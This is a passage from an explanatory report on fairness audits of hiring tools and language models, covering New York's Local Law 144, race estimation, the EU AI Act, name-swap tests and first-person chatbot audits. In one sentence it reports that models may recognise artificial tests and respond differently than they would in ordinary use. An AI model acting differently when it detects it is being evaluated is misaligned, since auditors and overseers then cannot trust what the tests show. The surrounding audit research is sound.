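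The averages mislead because they include people far above the cut-off, whom any lender would approve. Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel called this the problem of infra-marginality in a 2017 paper. They showed that it can distort results in practice, using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, where the outcome was whether a search found anything illegal. An auditor who has the scores can reduce the problem by comparing only people just above the cut-off. The outcome must also be free of measurement bias, and managers' ratings of new employees, for example, may be biased.

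### What New York's compulsory audits produced

Most organisations do not have to publish any of these comparisons, but New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires some employers to do so. The law took effect in July 2023 and applies to automated tools that replace or substantially assist an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor check it, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The employer must also repeat the audit every year.

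The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for these audits because the city kept no public collection of them. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, but none of those low ratios came from comparing the sexes alone.

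An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found more favourable results. Lucas Wright and colleagues collected 13 different audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, and 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The two results are closer than they look because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there would be about a 56% chance of at least one falling below it.

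The employers that publish audits may also be unrepresentative. Each employer decides whether its tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply, so an employer that expects bad results has a reason to decide that the law does not apply. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or is not covered by it. Some employers also replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which erased the record of any change.

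Many of the audits that employers did publish reveal little about those employers. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and from different kinds of job. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analyses. An employer can even rely on an audit that contains none of its own data. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's guidance because it appears to direct auditors to merge everything, a practice that hid the gaps in the pymetrics data.

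The law allows auditors to use test data if there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores contained no information about how the tool treats anyone. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Missing information was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could affect the results, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group and that the tool had selected either all or none of them. In the example with 300 women and 100 unknown applicants, the ratio for women could then range from 0.55 to 1.38. Under the same assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been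 below 0.8. When they divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The first assumption is deliberately extreme, but even the second leaves many of the reported results in doubt.

Using the median creates another problem, because few employers select exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median, but the top 20 is made up of 15 men and five women. The ratio at the median would be 1, but an employer that interviewed only the top 20 would have a ratio of 0.33.

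Despite these weaknesses, some companies described their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report the selection rate of applicants whose group is unknown, measure gaps at the cut-offs employers actually use, and file their reports in a public collection.

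### Who checked the audits

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its work in December 2025 (report 2024-N-6). According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison does not show how many other employers should have published one.

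The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied, including all those with duplicated results.

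Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. More enforcement could increase the number of published audits, but it would not stop audits from using pooled data or the median, which the city's rules allow.

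### The four-fifths rule in 2026

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule were based on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department argues that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent. Former agency leaders reply that the Supreme Court has enforced this part of the Act for many years without finding a conflict with the Constitution, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

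Federal personnel regulations dropped their references to the guidelines on 31 July. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC later sent its own withdrawal proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the withdrawal is projected to take effect in January 2027.

Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the Act, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to continue monitoring their selection rates. Local Law 144's calculations would not change either, since the law never adopted the 0.8 threshold. A separate EEOC proposal (2026) could affect the law more. It would end the requirement to file the annual workforce reports from which Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories, and the city might then have to define its own.

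### Finding out who belongs to which group

To make these comparisons, the auditor must know each person's group. The most direct way to find out is to ask applicants a voluntary question and hide the answers from the decision-makers. But many applicants leave it blank, and some employers that used pymetrics did not let pymetrics ask.

Auditors who instead estimate race from surnames and addresses often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts for where the person lives:

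chance of group, given name and area ∝ chance of group, given name × chance of area, given group

Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. If members of group B are four times as likely as members of group A to live in a particular area, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for group A and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for group B. A person with that surname in that area then has a 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%, chance of belonging to group B.

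The method assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It is least informative for surnames that several groups share. In the 2010 census, for example, about 71% of Americans named Smith were White and 23% were Black. A surname taken on marriage can also suggest the wrong group.

Errors unrelated to the decision make a gap look smaller, as in the earlier example of a lender whose gap shrank from 20 points to 12. But errors in estimated race are often related to the decision, because both depend on where people live. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants in a poor area and 80% in a rich one, regardless of race. Half of 1,000 Black applicants and a tenth of 1,000 White applicants live in the poor area. The true approval rates are 65% and 77%, a gap of 12 points. An auditor who classified everyone in the poor area as Black and everyone in the rich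 area as White would report a gap of 30 points.

Jiahao Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019 in mortgage applications, using location as a stand-in for race. Assigning each person to a group when their estimated probability passed a threshold generally exaggerated the gap between groups, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold. Dividing each person among the groups in proportion to their probabilities tended to understate the gap. An auditor can use both methods and compare the results, and can ask a sample of applicants for their race to check the estimates.

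### Sensitive data and bias under the EU AI Act

EU data protection law also makes these audits harder by restricting the use of sensitive data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. A company may therefore find it easier to compare men with women than to compare ethnic groups.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes a limited exception. The original 2024 text allows developers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring software, to process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, extends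 the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems and models, but the processing must still be strictly necessary. The exception does not oblige anyone to disclose their ethnicity, so missing answers remain a problem.

Article 10 also requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, especially when a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as with the policing program that kept sending officers back to the same districts. Developers must state what their data are supposed to measure, which should make it harder to use medical costs as a measure of need without anyone questioning the choice. They must also look for gaps in the data and take steps to prevent and reduce the biases they find. Unlike New York's law, the Act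 does not prescribe a particular ratio or require companies to publish results for each group.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring software and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

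## Paired tests of language models that judge people

A gap between groups in decision records may come from the system or from real differences between the applicants. A paired test rules out the second explanation by giving the system the same case twice and changing only a sign of group identity, called the cue, which is often a name. Because the auditor chooses the cue, the test doesn't require finding out each applicant's group. Most of the tests below are third-person audits, which examine how a model judges people described to it.

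Paired testing comes from experiments on employers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under Black-sounding and White-sounding names. In 2004 they reported that the White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts that gap at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. In a larger experiment published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

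An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so experiments on employers had to compare averages across different résumés. A language model can judge the same text twice in separate requests without any record of the first request.

### Running the test and calculating the gap

The auditor needs names that clearly signal a group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Men and women in the same racial group get the same surname, so the surname can't cause a difference between them. Using many names helps because any single name may also suggest an age, a social class or a famous person.

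A model may answer the same request differently each time, so the auditor submits each version several times and averages the scores. Some auditors instead set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. This makes the answers repeatable, but a small change in the instructions could still alter them.

For each application, the auditor subtracts the average score under one name from the average score under the other. If d₁ to dₙ are these differences for n applications, and s is their standard deviation, then:

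estimated gap = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

standard error = s / √n

The table shows invented scores for five applications.

| Application | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.6 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | +0.6 |
| Average | 3.6 | 3.8 | +0.2 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.32, so the standard error is 0.32 / √5, or 0.14. With five applications, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 points, and the true gap could easily be zero. With 500 applications and the same spread, the margin would be about 0.03 points.

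Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. The applications vary a lot in quality, but that variation cancels out when the auditor subtracts one version's score from the other's. If the same ten scores had come from ten different applications, the standard error would be 0.51, and the auditor would need about 13 times as many applications to reach the same precision.

When a model answers only yes or no, the gap between two groups depends on the pairs in which the two answers differ. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of applicants. In 953 pairs, only the applicant with the White-sounding name got a callback, and in 443, only the applicant with the Black-sounding name did. In the other 94% of pairs, both applicants got the same answer. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points.

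The researchers used each of about 6,000 job advertisements for four pairs. If a model is more biased on some advertisements than on others, the differences within an advertisement's four pairs will tend to be similar, and treating them as independent can make the standard error too small. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with each advertisement as a single unit and reached the same conclusions.

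### What a changed name can and cannot show

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran both kinds of audit on the same 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Each application included a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed before having GPT-3.5 rate the applicants from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants with a cut-off of 5 but less often with a cut-off of 4, and the rates were nearly equal with a cut-off of 3. Even a clear gap in pass rates would not have shown whether the model favoured a group or whether that group's applicants were better qualified.

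For the paired test, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. They also had the models identify each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the results matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

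Eight models then rated the applications. They generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White applicants. The racial gaps were smaller for the two models from Mistral, a French developer. Every version of an application had the same qualifications, so they cannot explain these gaps.

But real applicants differ in more than a name. A model that rejects everyone who has taken a career break would pass the paired test, because it would give both versions of each application the same answer, yet it would reject more women than men if women take more breaks. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity from the real applications, the impact ratios changed little, and software could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left.

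In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) signaled race by adding membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black, such as Howard, or mostly White, such as Georgetown. This was enough to bias the models' decisions. A college also suggests prestige and other things besides race, but the bias shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signals for race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

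An auditor could instead compare real applicants from different backgrounds. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) used 200 transcripts, half from Britain, to examine how models score job interviews across cultures. Such a comparison includes differences in how people speak, but the auditor again can't be sure that the candidates were equally good.

Recorded interviews add a voice and often a face. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) paired identical recordings of native speakers with different faces. In English, most of the commercial models reported a foreign accent when the face was Asian. In Korean, the same models raised their competence ratings for every face, with the largest increases for White and Black faces. A test that used only written transcripts would not detect either effect.

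### Audits that favour different groups

Some audits have found the opposite of what Gaebler and colleagues found. In 2024, researchers at the University of Washington reported that three language models strongly favored White-associated names when ranking résumés. In 2026, Gao and colleagues tested 14 models and found preferences in both directions in one experiment. That same year, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

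| Audit | Task | Result by race | Result by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington, three models | Rank résumés | White-associated names favoured 85% of the time | Female-associated names favoured 11% of the time |
| Gaebler and colleagues, eight models | Rate teaching applications from 1 to 5 | Most models moderately favoured minority applicants | Models moderately favoured women |
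| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Say yes or no to a phone interview | Favoured White applicants by 2.12 points | Favoured men by 1.92 points |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Say yes or no to a phone interview | Nine of 13 favoured Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 points; four had no clear gap | Ten of 12 favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points; two had no clear gap |

After a correction for testing so many models, seven of the later ones still favoured Black applicants and nine favoured women.

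The percentages in the first row measure something different from the gaps below them. Suppose a model scores every résumé 0.01 points higher under a White-sounding name. When it ranks two résumés that differ only in the name, it will always put the White-sounding name first, but if it instead accepts everyone above a cut-off, the name will change almost no decisions. A ranking can make a tiny preference look large, although that preference would still matter when an employer interviews only the top few candidates.

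*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran that supports this explanation. They published their analysis plan in advance and tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. Asking for ratings rather than rankings had about as large an effect as changing the names.

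Results also vary by model. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black applicants by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues argue that the direction of bias changed between models from 2023 and those from 2024 onwards. However, they tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities. Gaebler's team used a January 2024 version and full application files, whereas Gao's team used a May 2023 version and short profiles. The model version or the task could explain the different results.

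Bias may be greater in other tasks than in hiring. *VIBE* (2026) tested models that take recorded speech as input, and found that a speaker's accent affected the models' answers least when they reviewed job candidates and most when they gave advice. On one set of recordings, its bias score averaged 1.97 for reviewing candidates and 8.25 for giving advice.

### Do artificial prompts hide bias or exaggerate it?

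A common objection to these audits is that no employer gives a model a short invented profile and asks for a one-word answer. Earlier studies with simple prompts had found that telling the model to ignore race and gender removed most bias. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this holds in more realistic conditions. They kept the instructions against bias and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

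The models showed little bias with the simple prompts. With the added details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and every gap favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. This happened with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as with smaller open models. The models' written reasoning sounded neutral, so an auditor who read nothing else would not have noticed the bias.

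One possible reason is that lenient instructions leave little room for acceptance rates to differ. If a model accepts 98% of applicants under either name, a mild preference can change very few decisions, but asking for only the top 10% puts many more applicants near the cut-off. This could not explain every case, because company details alone could also produce a bias.

These results make it harder to trust a simple test that finds no bias. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap by race or gender in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but the researchers gave it only brief profiles and switched off its reasoning. An employer that adds its own instructions might get a different result. Models may also recognise an artificial test, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did with the Implicit Association Test, and respond differently than they would in ordinary use.

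But realistic details do not always change the result. Gaebler and colleagues repeated their test of GPT-3.5 with four rewordings of the instructions, without the interview transcripts, and with a reminder of federal guidance on discrimination. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, in case the model was matching teachers to pupils. The gaps varied only modestly across these versions. This may be because the original test already used long, real documents.

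Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model instead of the instructions. They compared a model's average internal activity on texts about two groups, such as Black and White people, and treated the difference as the model's signal for race. They then fixed that signal at the midpoint between the groups while the model judged applicants. This reduced every gap to less than 2.5 points, and most to less than 1. The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial chatbots lack.

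### Scoring call-centre staff

Employers also use language models to assess current employees. Call centre supervisors have traditionally reviewed fewer than 5% of calls, while a model can score all of them, and the scores can affect pay and promotion. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real call transcripts. The researchers work for Observe.AI, which sells call centre software.

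The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee had acknowledged the customer's concern. The researchers changed one detail at a time, including the employee's name, signs of religion or disability, job title and level of politeness. The answer changed in 5.4% to 13.0% of pairs. Telling the model the employee's past scores had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4% of answers. Larger models with more safety training were more consistent, but the most accurate models were not necessarily the fairest. Instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly.

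These flip rates are not directly comparable with the hiring gaps, because a flip counts the same in either direction. If changing a man's name to a woman's helps the employee in five calls out of 100 and hurts them in another five, the flip rate is 10% but the average gap is zero. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 15% of pairs, but its racial gap was 3 points because most of the differences cancelled out.

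Some verdicts may also flip by chance. An auditor can estimate how many by submitting each transcript twice unchanged, then compare that flip rate with the rate after a name change. Flips with no consistent direction are not evidence that the model favours a group, but they still matter to employees, whose bonuses shouldn't depend on an unstable verdict.

### Blame in relationship disputes

People also ask chatbots who is at fault in an argument. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a benchmark of 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has behaved badly and asks for an opinion. In one, the narrator has secretly listened to a partner's private recordings. Each scenario has a version that begins "I am a man" and one that begins "I am a woman". Unlike in the hiring tests, the person being judged is the user.

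All ten models were harsher on men in the relationship disputes, fully blaming them about 23 percentage points more often than they fully blamed women. GPT-5.4, for example, fully blamed men in 90.2% of cases and women in 67.9%. In disputes with colleagues or strangers, the average gap was about 6 points. The gaps tended to be smaller for more serious misconduct.

Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, had classified the answers, so the researchers checked its classifications. When they used GPT-5.4 instead, 97.5% of the gaps had the same direction. Three people also compared 200 pairs of answers without seeing the narrator's gender, and their majority verdict on which answer gave more blame matched Gemini's in 78% of pairs.

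In the relationship scenarios, the man always has a girlfriend and the woman always has a boyfriend, so changing one person's gender also changes the partner's. The models may be harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. The public disputes avoid this problem because the other person has no stated gender. But subtracting 6 from 23 would not give the effect of the partner's gender, since the two sets of disputes also differ in other ways.

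*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses 11,270 real disputes from a Reddit forum where users vote on who is in the wrong. The researchers rewrote each dispute with all four combinations of the narrator's and the other person's gender, so they could change one person's gender while keeping the other's the same. In a check of 50 rewritten posts, human readers identified the intended gender 88% of the time for each person, so some of the gender cues were unclear.

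Popular AI (2026), in *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?*, reports results for four models. The odds that the model blamed the narrator were 9% to 52% lower when the narrator was a woman, and 2.7 to 9.2 times higher when the other person was a woman. Much of the gap in the relationship scenarios may therefore come from how the models treat the partner.

These ratios can be large even though gender changed only a minority of the verdicts. In the hiring test of GPT-3.5-turbo, the 953 and 443 pairs give a ratio of 2.2, but most decisions stayed the same. Popular AI also describes a study with a much smaller effect, in which models assigned men 0.16 points more fault than women on a scale from 0 to 7.

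### Does post-training explain the direction?

Many of the recent gaps favour groups that older systems had disadvantaged. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected during post-training, and note that models which favour Black applicants also tend to favour women. A single change in training could produce both gaps. Post-training had a similar effect on OLMo 3, which wrote about more female characters at each stage. But models released in different years also differ in size, training text and much else, so comparing them can't identify the cause.

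A stronger test compares versions of the same model. Si and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The table shows how many percentage points more often each version put the full blame on men.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Relationship disputes | Public disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| Trained to follow instructions | 25.6 | 12.9 |
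| Trained to reason before answering | 38.4 | 6.7 |

In relationship disputes, the gap was three to five times as large after post-training. In public disputes, it grew slightly in one version and shrank in the other. The base model already blamed men more often in both kinds of dispute, so post-training did not create the whole gap. As with OLMo 3, the base model's answers are harder to compare with the later versions' answers.

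This result comes from one small model judging disputes, and the cause may be different in hiring. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues compared separate models, most of them from different developers. Repeating it on successive versions of an open model such as OLMo 3 would show whether the preference for Black and female applicants appears during post-training and, if so, at which stage.

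## Audits of how chatbots answer different users

A chatbot that scores identical job applications equally may still treat its own users unequally. In hiring tests, the chatbot judges someone described in the prompt, but people mostly ask chatbots for help with their own lives, such as writing a résumé or deciding whether to see a doctor. The chatbot may infer who they are from a name, a turn of phrase or an earlier conversation, and answer them differently.

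Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, give the example of two people who ask a chatbot for the same help negotiating a salary. The chatbot gives one of them assertive tactics and the other hedged suggestions. A hiring audit would miss this difference because the chatbot has not ranked or rejected anyone. A first-person audit looks for such differences by varying the user and comparing the answers.

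### Three kinds of signal

Abeliuk and colleagues divide the signals that can reveal a user's identity into three types. One type is surface markers, such as names and places, which let a model guess facts the user never states. A single marker can suggest several such facts. In Chile, for example, the name María Quispe suggests both ethnicity and social class.

Writing style includes dialect, grammar and formality. Every message has a style, so users can't withhold this signal as they can a name. The third type of signal is stated identity, as when someone writes "I am gay" or mentions a diagnosis of depression. A chatbot with memory may store all three.

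Some signals also contain information that the chatbot should use. A user who mentions being vice-president of strategy at a consulting firm reveals high status, but also a professional background that could justify different advice.

### Rules for a first-person audit

Abeliuk and colleagues propose five design rules. The auditor should keep the request identical word for word and vary only the signal. When the signal is dialect, the wording has to change, but the meaning should stay the same. The auditor should use signals that real users give, and test them both separately and in combination, because the effect of a low-status name may differ between women and men. The test should resemble real use, if possible with conversations of several turns.

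The last rule is to measure several aspects of each answer, since unequal treatment may appear only as a vaguer tone or a shorter list of options. Auditors can measure vocabulary and sentence structure, hedging and warmth, which information the answer includes, whether its facts stay the same across users, and any number it recommends, such as a salary. They should choose the measures in advance so they can't report only those that show significant differences.

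The first two rules can conflict because people from different backgrounds tend to phrase the same request differently, and a test with fixed wording removes that difference. Abeliuk and colleagues accept that auditors must choose between control and realism, and ask them to say which they chose.

### Chilean names

Abeliuk and colleagues tried out the framework using names that Chileans associate with high or low social status. Each message began with "My name is" in Spanish, followed by a request for practical advice in one of nine areas. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and two Alibaba models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3.6-27B.

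The differences were small and mostly not significant. The largest were in employment advice, where GPT-4o mini's answers to high-status names were 0.48 standard deviations more positive in tone. If tone scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer to a high-status name would be more positive than one to a low-status name about 63% of the time. Answers to low-status names contained both more hedging and more emphatic wording, a combination the researchers found patronising. Another language model rated the answers to high-status names 0.26 standard deviations more helpful, but when the researchers separated the results by gender, this gap appeared only among women.

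Qwen-2.5-7B's tone, by contrast, was 0.37 standard deviations more positive with low-status names. Qwen-3.6-27B showed no significant difference in tone or hedging. An auditor therefore can't assume that a bias found in one model has the same direction in another.

The evidence for a bias in employment advice is only moderate. The researchers highlighted this area because it had the largest effects, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons across all the areas, models and measures they tested. The helpfulness ratings are also rough. In a check of 198 answers, their correlation with the average human rating was 0.42.

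### OpenAI's study of names

The best-known first-person audit, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), came from ChatGPT's developer. When it was published, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the first message from real conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. Their data included 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users, with personal details removed, and prompts from two public collections. They identified 66 common tasks, which covered about a third of the prompts, and tested six models.

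A language model graded the answers, which reduced the number of private chats that people had to read. For each prompt, it compared two answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. When the researchers at first told the grader which answer had gone to whom, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. They therefore hid the groups and had the grader determine which answer a stereotype would assign to women and which to men.

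Chance can also produce what looks like a stereotype, because a chatbot may answer the same request differently each time. One prompt in the study asked for "ECE" projects, and ChatGPT sometimes took this to mean education and sometimes engineering. Suppose it chooses education half the time for everyone. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering. In another 25%, it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse pairs from the forward ones:

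net stereotype rate = forward rate − reverse rate

The result here is zero, as it should be. If women instead get education 60% of the time and men 40%, the forward rate is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and the reverse rate is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The net rate is 20%, the same as the gap between 60% and 40%.

In a random sample of prompts, fewer than 0.1% of pairs showed harmful gender stereotypes for every model. The rate was higher on open-ended tasks, and it exceeded 2% when users asked GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, to write a story. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. A model can therefore have a low overall rate but a much higher one on a particular task.

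Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality between answers to different users. They also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards preferred answers, and found that bias was 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. When asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini gave a user named Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants, and a user named Anthony an answer about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model gave both users the answer to 44 divided by 4, which is 11.

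Post-training had the opposite effect on the small Qwen model that judged relationship disputes, widening the gap in blame. Both results can be correct because the two studies used different models, tasks and measures. Neither shows what post-training does in general.

The results for race are less certain because the grader matched human raters less closely than it did for gender. It may have missed stereotypes that people would notice or flagged ones they would dismiss. Harmful racial stereotypes generally received lower ratings than gender stereotypes, with exceptions in travel and in restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name.

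OpenAI acknowledged in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* that not all users tell ChatGPT their name and that other information probably affects the answers too. The company has continued to test for this kind of bias, and its system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, includes a first-person fairness evaluation.

### Four cues for the same user

Auditors can generalize from a test based on names to all users only if other signs of identity have similar effects. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, checked whether they do, using 14.8 million prompts. They tested Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 on three questions: whether to seek medical care, what starting salary to ask for, and whether someone's treatment of the user was illegal. They chose cases in which the right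 answer does not depend on the user's race or gender, so they could treat any gap between groups as bias.

The researchers indicated that a user was Black or White, and male or female, in up to four ways. The first two used a memory note that either gave the user's first name or stated their race and gender. The third used an earlier conversation from a real American user whose race and gender were on record. The fourth used dialect and indicated only race. The researchers translated the request into African American Language (AAL) and had a native speaker review the translations.

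For each prompt, one audit measured how far a cue to the user's race moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. It then correlated these shifts across prompts. The correlation was 0.98 between Black and White users with the same kind of cue, but averaged 0.66 between users of the same race with different kinds of cue. The kind of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the user's race did.

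The models could have treated Black and White users unequally even with a correlation of 0.98. Suppose a name lowers the suggested salary on three prompts by $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 for White users, and by $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000 for Black users. The correlation is 1, but the suggested salary is $1,000 lower for Black users on every prompt.

Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes. With names and earlier conversations, results for Black and White users were usually close to equal, but stated race and dialect often produced gaps. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results for which race did better, and the count was also eight for gender. An auditor who used only one cue would have found a gap in a different direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

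Results based on names rarely differed from the majority, which is some reassurance for auditors who use names, although the majority could also be wrong. Results based on dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations, and those based on earlier conversations differed in five.

### Why a test with names can find nothing

One explanation is that models often fail to connect a name with a race. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to classify the user as Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often two of the models correctly classified a Black user from each cue.

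| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists of names) | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

If a model recognises 20% of Black users by name and suggests salaries 5% lower to those it recognises, the average gap will be only 1%. A small audit could miss that gap, and users who state their race would face the full 5%. Gaebler's team checked whether models recognised the intended group in their hiring test and found that they usually did.

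The race a model inferred also predicted its answers better than the race the researchers signalled. In salary advice from GPT-5.2, inferred race was associated with a difference of about $1,240, compared with $238 for signalled race, which was not statistically significant.

But models can respond to a cue without recognising the writer's group. OLMo 2 never identified a writer of AAL as Black, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of the other two models. Dialect changes vocabulary and sentence structure, and an earlier conversation adds length and new topics. Tonneau and colleagues found that a simple measure of reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations. They also cite later work by Vera Neplenbroek and colleagues, who found that the topic of an earlier conversation is an important predictor of the advice that follows.

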